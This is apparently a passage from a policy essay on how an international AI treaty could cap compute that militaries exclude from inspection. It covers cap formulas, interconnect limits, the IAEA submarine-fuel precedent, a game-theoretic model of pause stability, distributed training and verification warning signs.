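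The administration's building plans would exceed every cap in the tables. At the middle price, the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal would buy about 740,000 H100e, three times the largest cap and eight times the cap for the smaller freeze. Even at the highest price, it would buy twice the largest cap. The intelligence agencies' separate $9 billion would buy about 230,000 H100e at the middle price, almost enough to fill the largest cap. No plausible choice of inputs brings the whole request within a cap that also allows for better methods and some hidden chips.

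For now the conflict is mostly with the Pentagon's plans, because Congress had not approved the money by the end of November. If a cap is agreed before Congress pays, the Pentagon would have to give up a purchase, but after that it would have to open machines it already used to inspection or scrap them. Defense ministries resist that much more strongly.

Part of the planned demand is not military. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the entire federal government. Tax offices and health agencies have little reason to keep inspectors away from their chips, so negotiators could insist that civilian work run elsewhere. They would meet some resistance, because the Pentagon wants to rely less on outsiders. The same budget request includes $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which Defence Blog describes as computing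 power that the government owns and controls outright, as an alternative to commercial clouds.

Intelligence agencies would be more reluctant to move secret work to inspected commercial data centers. They could already ease their shortage by handling some problems on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials said this could expose classified information, according to the *New York Times* report. A tight cap would push agencies to take that risk every day, so they would lobby against the treaty.

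A more promising compromise would let a military keep many chips that can run models but cannot easily train large ones together. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a model's input and output text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary training. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips and some way to monitor them, but would not need to see any code.

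How much limiting the connections between groups of chips helps depends on the treaty. If the chips are H100s, one isolated group of 128 would need about 350 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so under a freeze a ministry might safely keep many such groups. The same group could pass 10^24 FLOP in eight and a half months, so the limit would do little to enforce the draft ban. Training methods that need far less communication between groups would weaken the limit in both cases. Much of post-training also consists of a model producing many attempts at a task, which resembles everyday use and needs little traffic between groups. The owner could also rewire the room after the inspectors left, unless the inspectors sealed the cables or came back often.

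Scher and Thiergart's concern about distributed training is also a reason to apply the cap to a country's total rather than to each site. Several sites of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, and a government trying to escape notice has more reason than a company to accept the inefficiency. Exempting every site too small for a large run would spare many bases a visit, but it could let a distributed run go undetected.

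### Strong civilian AI or none

The same military exclusion can be much riskier under one treaty than another, depending on what everyone else is allowed to do. One argument holds that a large exclusion is tolerable if permitted civilian AI is strong, but dangerous if governments have dismantled civilian compute. The Plan A team raises a version of this concern when it worries about 100,000 secret GPUs in a world that has stopped making chips.

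The arithmetic supports the argument as far as relative power goes. In six months, 100,000 H100e can deliver about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If companies may train with 10^28 FLOP under inspection, a secret run of that size is about one-eighteenth as large as the largest legal run, and the resulting model would probably be worse than what other countries already use. If the legal limit is 10^24 FLOP, the secret run is 550 times the size of any run its rivals may legally attempt. The same 100,000 H100e would be 0.17% of a world stock of 60 million, but 17% of what remained if governments destroyed 99% of that stock.

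A military exclusion would also cancel one benefit of dismantling chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a dangerous system, in full view of other countries. That breakout time assumes that no new methods shorten it and that the country starts with nothing. A military allowed to keep 100,000 chips would skip the decade, and its breakout time would be the months or years that training took. The military exclusion therefore largely determines how much a treaty achieves by destroying civilian chips.

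Strong civilian AI can also help a violator, however. Excluded chips can run whatever model their owner obtains, so a better civilian model gives a violator a better starting point and probably lowers *f*. It may also help with the research that raises *a*. Scher and colleagues find it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for that to matter much, but warned that verification would get harder the longer developers kept improving them. If models become able to do most AI research themselves, a cap derived from the size of a training run would miss the main risk, because a military could make progress by running models without starting a large training run.

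Having more civilian data centers also leaves more compute for a government to seize. One critic of Plan A described its growing stock of regulated compute as "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. Under such a treaty, a military exclusion of 100,000 H100e adds little to what a government could openly seize. That is a reason to tolerate the exclusion, but the risk of seizure remains.

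Whether a negotiator accepts the argument should depend on which outcome they fear. If they fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, strong permitted AI offers real protection, and the cap can grow along with the legal limit. Scher and colleagues instead compare the creation of even one superintelligence, by anyone, to a mass nuclear exchange. On that view, it doesn't help that other countries have good models too, and a civilian industry close to superintelligence only leaves a secret project with less progress to make. The argument is strongest for treaties that keep civilian AI strong but well short of automating its own development, and under those treaties an exclusion in the tens of thousands of H100e could be reasonable. If civilian compute is gone, the exclusion should be close to zero, or the sites should be open to inspection.

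### The rule for submarine fuel

Nuclear safeguards already allow a military exclusion, with no limit on its size. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons, but not to use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state may withdraw material from inspection for such a use. It must promise not to make weapons with the material, settle the arrangements with the agency, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, allows each party no more than one tonne of the most dangerous agents for its permitted purposes.

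The rule went unused for decades, until Brazil and Australia prepared to rely on it. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA in 2022 about fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*. Brazil enriches its own uranium and plans to keep the fuel at a low enrichment, which makes it less useful for a bomb. But because Brazil will also produce the fuel itself, it matters a great deal when the exclusion begins. Inspection could continue until workers load the uranium into the submarine's reactor, or it could end much earlier, while the uranium is still passing through the fuel factory in forms that are easier to divert.

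Australia plans to get its submarines through AUKUS, a 2021 security partnership with the United States and Britain. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and each reactor probably holds several hundred kilograms of it, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. A cap that followed the same logic as the formula for chips would rule out even one boat. The three governments instead propose to deliver the reactors as sealed, welded units that never need refueling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the program.

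Sealing works for uranium because getting it out would be slow and conspicuous. Someone would have to take a submarine out of service, cut into it, remove intensely radioactive fuel and process it in a plant that Australia does not have. Chip operators could switch from answering analysts' questions to training a model the same day, and the building would look the same from outside. Because no physical delay protects the other parties, an exclusion for chips needs a numerical cap.

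Other parts of the submarine rule would transfer better. A government could declare its total of excluded chips without describing their use, just as states must declare the total uranium they withdraw from inspection. The treaty could also specify when the exclusion starts. If it started when chips enter a named building instead of when a ministry orders them, inspectors could still check shipments and warehouses. The treaty could require chips to return to inspection when a military retires or sells them. Isolated groups of chips with sealed cables would roughly correspond to the submarine's welded reactor, but would be far easier to open.

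China has objected to AUKUS at the IAEA since 2021, arguing that it would give weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons and that existing safeguards cannot cover it. If the United States asked for an uncapped exclusion, Chinese negotiators could make nearly the same case against several hundred thousand uninspected chips.

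## Keeping the cap effective as conditions change

A cap that is safe on signing day can become unsafe within a year, even if nobody cheats. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a violation. The world's stock of chips also keeps growing, so inspectors who miss the same share each year miss more chips. Suppose a treaty freezes training at Grok 4's estimated size, and one government has 30,000 hidden H100e when it signs. The cap formula allows it to exclude 61,000 H100e. If methods improve threefold in a year and its hidden stock triples, the formula gives about −60,000, so no exclusion is safe.

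### Gan's model of a shrinking window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two rivals could sustain a 36-month pause in AI development. The leader starts six months ahead. If the follower secretly keeps working, it advances through its own research and by picking up ideas the leader has already found, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. The follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to cover a six-month lead. For a follower whose own research runs at a steady speed *a*, with a gap *G* and a monthly diffusion rate *δ*:

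**Catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ**

In the full model, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The leader's progress is frozen, so a follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but more capacity, and takes less time to catch up.

Gan then asks whether each government would still want the agreement. He gives each one a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring finds evidence of cheating at random, at a rate that rises with spending. If a government is caught cheating within the catch-up time, both sides race and its payoff is 1.0. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in that time must be at least 32%,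 because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5, the payoff from pausing. As the catch-up time shrinks, governments must spend more on monitoring to keep the chance at 32%.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
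| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Both governments would rather race once the payoff falls below 1.0, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time reaches the "critical window" of 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the governments never agree. If they need two months to restart development after catching a cheat, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

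These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and on strategic control, and he took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario work. He also fixes the time the follower has to respond to cheating by the leader at 12 months; if that time shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The model assumes that every finding is true and public. It also counts being overtaken as losing, although in his calibration the leader still reaches the final milestone first. The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates.

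A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either government in the example would pay for. A negotiator who fears even one undetected violation should therefore treat Gan's dates as too generous.

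### What an exclusion would add to the model

Gan's model assumes that monitoring is equally likely to expose cheating wherever the chips are, so it does not cover sites that inspectors cannot enter. If the same spending on monitoring were 20% less likely to expose cheating at those sites, the critical window would lengthen to 8.6 months and cooperation would end at month 12 instead of month 18.9. If it were half as likely, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost of monitoring, and the governments would never reach an agreement.

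If a cap limited a secret project to a fixed stock of excluded chips, its compute would not grow, and starting later would give it no advantage. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, so stopping the growth would lengthen it further. The cap would then lose its effect mainly through better methods, which the model does not treat separately from compute.

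The fixed stock would still have to be small. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying. If the leader had 7 million H100e, roughly OpenAI's projected total for the end of 2026, 1.7% would be about 120,000 H100e, which is within the range estimated for American military compute.

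### Choosing what the cap measures

If negotiators agree to exclude 30,000 H100e from inspection, they could write that exclusion into the treaty in at least five ways, which would allow very different amounts of compute two years later.

| Form of cap | Limit at signing | Compute allowed after two years | What the owner reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 30,000 H100s | 76,000 H100e | Chip count |
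| Total FLOP per second | 3 × 10^19 | 30,000 H100e | Chip count and models |
| Electrical power | 27 megawatts | 77,000 H100e | Each site's power use |
| Limit per site | 3,000 H100e at each of ten sites | Unlimited, if the owner can add sites | Location and size of sites |
| Share of national compute | 0.07% of 43 million H100e | 270,000 H100e | Little beyond the national total |

The second row assumes that the military replaces its H100s with chips like those in the Naval Postgraduate School's rack. The power row assumes that computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold each year, and the last row assumes that the national stock triples each year. None of the figures allows for better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, 30,000 H100e can do as much after two years as 270,000 could at signing.

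A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to explain and reveals the least. It would stop a ministry from buying in bulk, but it would encourage upgrades, because the ministry could more than double its compute by replacing old chips with new ones.

A limit on total FLOP per second removes that incentive. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals. Only four give numerical limits, and two of those limit processing speed as well as the size of training runs. The lower speed limit is 10^19 FLOP per second, or 10,000 H100e, and the higher is ten times that. The parties would have to agree on a rating for every type of chip, and the owner would have to disclose which generations it holds, which would show a rival how modern its equipment is. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that memory speed and the links between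 chips also affect what a cluster can train. They consider those measures too complex and variable for the main limit and would use them for secondary checks.

Foreign governments can check a data center's power use without entering the building. Baker and colleagues include power meters among the devices that could help verify what it does. Checking power use against a limit would expose a large hidden expansion, but the limit would need to fall by a factor of 1.6 each year to keep compute constant. The readings could also reveal military activity, such as a base preparing for an operation.

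A limit per site makes it harder to complete a large training run quickly in one place, but it does not limit the national total. A cap set as a share of national compute works badly while civilian AI is growing, because the military allowance grows too. This kind of cap also gives a government a reason to overstate its commercial stock. It would work better under a treaty that dismantles commercial chips, since the military allowance would then shrink.

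The best combination is probably a national limit on total FLOP per second and, as a cross-check, a power limit at each named site that falls over time. A ministry that understated its chips would then also have to hide the electricity they used.

### Why limits on each site weaken

Site limits rely on the difficulty of training one model in many places, which, as Scher and Thiergart warn, new methods may remove.

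In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported an advance on DiLoCo, its method for training with little traffic between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In separate tests its models scored about the same as ordinarily trained ones (64.1% versus 64.4% on average). The method also worked with a mix of older and newer chips, so the Pentagon's collection of separately bought clusters may be less of an obstacle to training across them than it looks. However, leading models are still many times larger than 12 billion parameters.

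*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for one owner training across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for many owners pooling their chips. A military would be doing distributed training, which is easier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized runs are growing about 20-fold a year, but that their organizers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. A government with excluded chips already has its compute. Distance alone would not prevent a run either, since Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that developers could feasibly spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

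*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could split training among cloud providers, much as money launderers split large deposits to stay below reporting limits. A defense ministry could split training among bases in the same way. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100e would each look modest, but together they could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months if they lost no efficiency. The paper adds that if distributed training keeps growing, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

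Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for traffic that resembles training. Traffic monitoring would do little against a military that uses its own encrypted network. Site limits are still worth having alongside a national total, because coordinating many bases takes time and involves more people.

### Scheduled reductions and reviews

If methods improve threefold a year, the cap has to fall threefold a year. With a single annual cut, the cap would be three times too high just before each reduction. The parties could avoid that by cutting it by 24% every quarter, which compounds to a threefold reduction over the year. They could instead set the first year's cap at the level the formula gives for the end of that year. Under a freeze at Grok 4's size, that would be about 30,000 H100e rather than 91,000.

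Actual reductions would be less even than this, because El Capitan, the nuclear-weapons machine with about 43,000 H100e, cannot shrink by 24%. The treaty could let each ministry choose which machines leave the exclusion. The ministry would open those machines to inspectors and keep using them for permitted work, which it would probably accept more readily than scrapping them.

The parties would also have to agree on how fast methods are improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a standing panel of experts and a broad set of capability tests. When a model matches an earlier score with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. They cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. For a military cap, the panel would see progress only in the laboratories inspectors can visit, so it would have to leave a safety margin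 for secret research.

The treaty should make reductions in the military cap automatic unless both sides agree to suspend them. Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default for emergency changes, which lapse unless both countries accept them. Under that rule, the country with more to gain from a large exclusion could block every cut to the cap by refusing to agree.

Treaties also need a date on which the parties reconsider the whole bargain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term, a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The 1991 START treaty ran for 15 years and New START for ten, each with possible five-year extensions. Terms that long may suit a treaty as a whole, but a cap needs reviewing far more often. If a cap of 91,000 H100e had to fall threefold each year, it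 would be about 370 after five years, the equivalent of two racks like the Navy's. In Gan's example, cooperation could fail within a year if restarting takes two months, so it seems sensible to review the cap at least every six months.

Reviews should also tighten the deadline for detecting violations. Gan describes a follower that starts cheating 12 months into a pause and catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who discovered the cheating ten months after it began would meet a one-year deadline set at signing, but the follower would already have caught up.

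Finke bases the four months' notice on the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, because he is worried about a country outside the treaty catching up. A party that withdraws with excluded chips would not need to build a data center. The treaty could end the exclusion on the day a government gives notice, so that inspectors can see those chips throughout the notice period.

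A review doesn't have to lower the cap. In Plan A, the United States and China raise the permitted level of AI together. If the legal training limit rose threefold a year and methods improved at the same rate, the formula would keep the cap the same size, even though the permitted models would become much more powerful.

The exclusion could also end once inspectors can check military chips without learning secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for tamper-resistant equipment that monitors the compute used in military AI, but governments would first need to develop and trust it.

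No schedule will work forever. Astral Codex Ten points out that once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide the few machines needed, and governments that distrust each other could no longer rely on a deal.

### Warning signs from excluded sites

Between reviews, other governments can watch for changes that a secret training run would probably cause. The signs below are inferences from how training works, and nobody has tested them on a military site.

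| Sign | Why a violation might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Power use rises with no announced construction | The owner added chips or is running them harder | A new radar, hot weather or a military crisis |
| Power use stays level day and night for weeks | Training runs continuously, while analysts mostly work in shifts | A backlog of automated work, such as translating intercepts |
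| Agencies suddenly move routine AI work to commercial clouds | Training has displaced the normal military workload | Repairs or an equipment upgrade |
| Steady traffic appears between excluded sites | Several sites are training one model | Backups or shared databases |

A halt in normal work may be the most useful of these signs, because a military with few spare chips would have to interrupt something to train a large model. Outsiders could not see the halt itself, but inspectors at commercial data centers might notice government work moving there. A ministry could hide the halt by keeping some services running and accepting a slower training run.

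Power triggers work only for large violations. At a 30-megawatt site, a 10% rise in power use could run about 3,300 extra H100e. That is far less than breaking a freeze would take, but enough to pass the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in ten days. Under a ceiling that low, the parties would have to rely on informants and spies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence gathering is also available now, but third parties have difficulty checking a spy agency's claims.

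The treaty should spell out what happens after a warning sign appears, because the parties might otherwise spend the response window arguing about procedure. For example, the owner could have two weeks to explain and another two weeks to offer a limited check, in which inspectors might count racks, examine sealed cables or read power logs without seeing any code. If doubts remained, the owner would switch off the chips in question and let the other side's inspectors confirm that they were off. Barnett describes this as a last resort for commercial chips when governments do not trust the monitoring. If the owner refused, the site would lose its exemption, and the other parties could impose sanctions or resume their own development. Baker and colleagues observe that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI treaty could use the same presumption.

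The threat to resume development deters cheating only if other governments would carry it out. In Gan's example they would, because the strategic value they recover by restarting (1.2) exceeds the expense and added risk (0.8). But when he substitutes the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, waiting is better than racing for the first 6.1 months, so a cheater would have no reason to fear a restart. Governments frightened enough of AI to sign a strict treaty may face similar incentives, and they would need penalties that do not involve racing.

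A false alarm is most likely during a military crisis, when a base uses more power and its owner least wants to explain why. The treaty could let a ministry announce a temporary increase in advance, but a government could abuse this, so each announced increase should have a short time limit and be checked afterward.

### Countries with unequal stocks

The United States probably has about five times as much military compute as China, although the Chinese figure is a crude guess. If both had the same cap of 91,000 H100e, the United States might have to open some machines to inspection, while China's military could expand its compute three- to ninefold. If each country instead froze its military compute at the present level, the American lead would become permanent. A cap of 0.2% of national compute would also favor the United States. If the world has 60 million H100e, with 72% in the United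 States and 10% in China, that cap would allow the United States about 86,000 H100e and China about 12,000.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that preserves American superiority. The post's author doubts that any terms would satisfy both countries if that is right, but notes that seemingly impossible deals sometimes succeed under enough pressure. The Washington Naval Treaty is a discouraging precedent for unequal limits. It allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

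Letting the PLA build up to an American-sized exclusion would also leave the United States less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a lopsided balance can shorten an agreement. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the agreement's last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

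The best starting point is probably an equal cap set near the smaller country's holdings, because the danger depends on what a stock of compute can train, not on who owns it. A cap of 30,000 H100e would match the high guess for the PLA's holdings. The United States would have to open El Capitan and perhaps much more to inspection, so it would want something in return, such as better access to Chinese commercial data centers.

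Negotiators would also have to decide whether each ally gets its own cap. If each of NATO's 32 members could exclude 10,000 H100e, the alliance could hold 320,000, while China could hold only 10,000. Distributed training makes this a practical concern. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* counts about 123,000 H100e in operation across Europe at the start of 2026. The individual clusters are too small for frontier training, but the report explains that distributed training could let their owners pool them. The treaty should therefore either cap each alliance as a whole or forbid its members to link excluded sites across borders.
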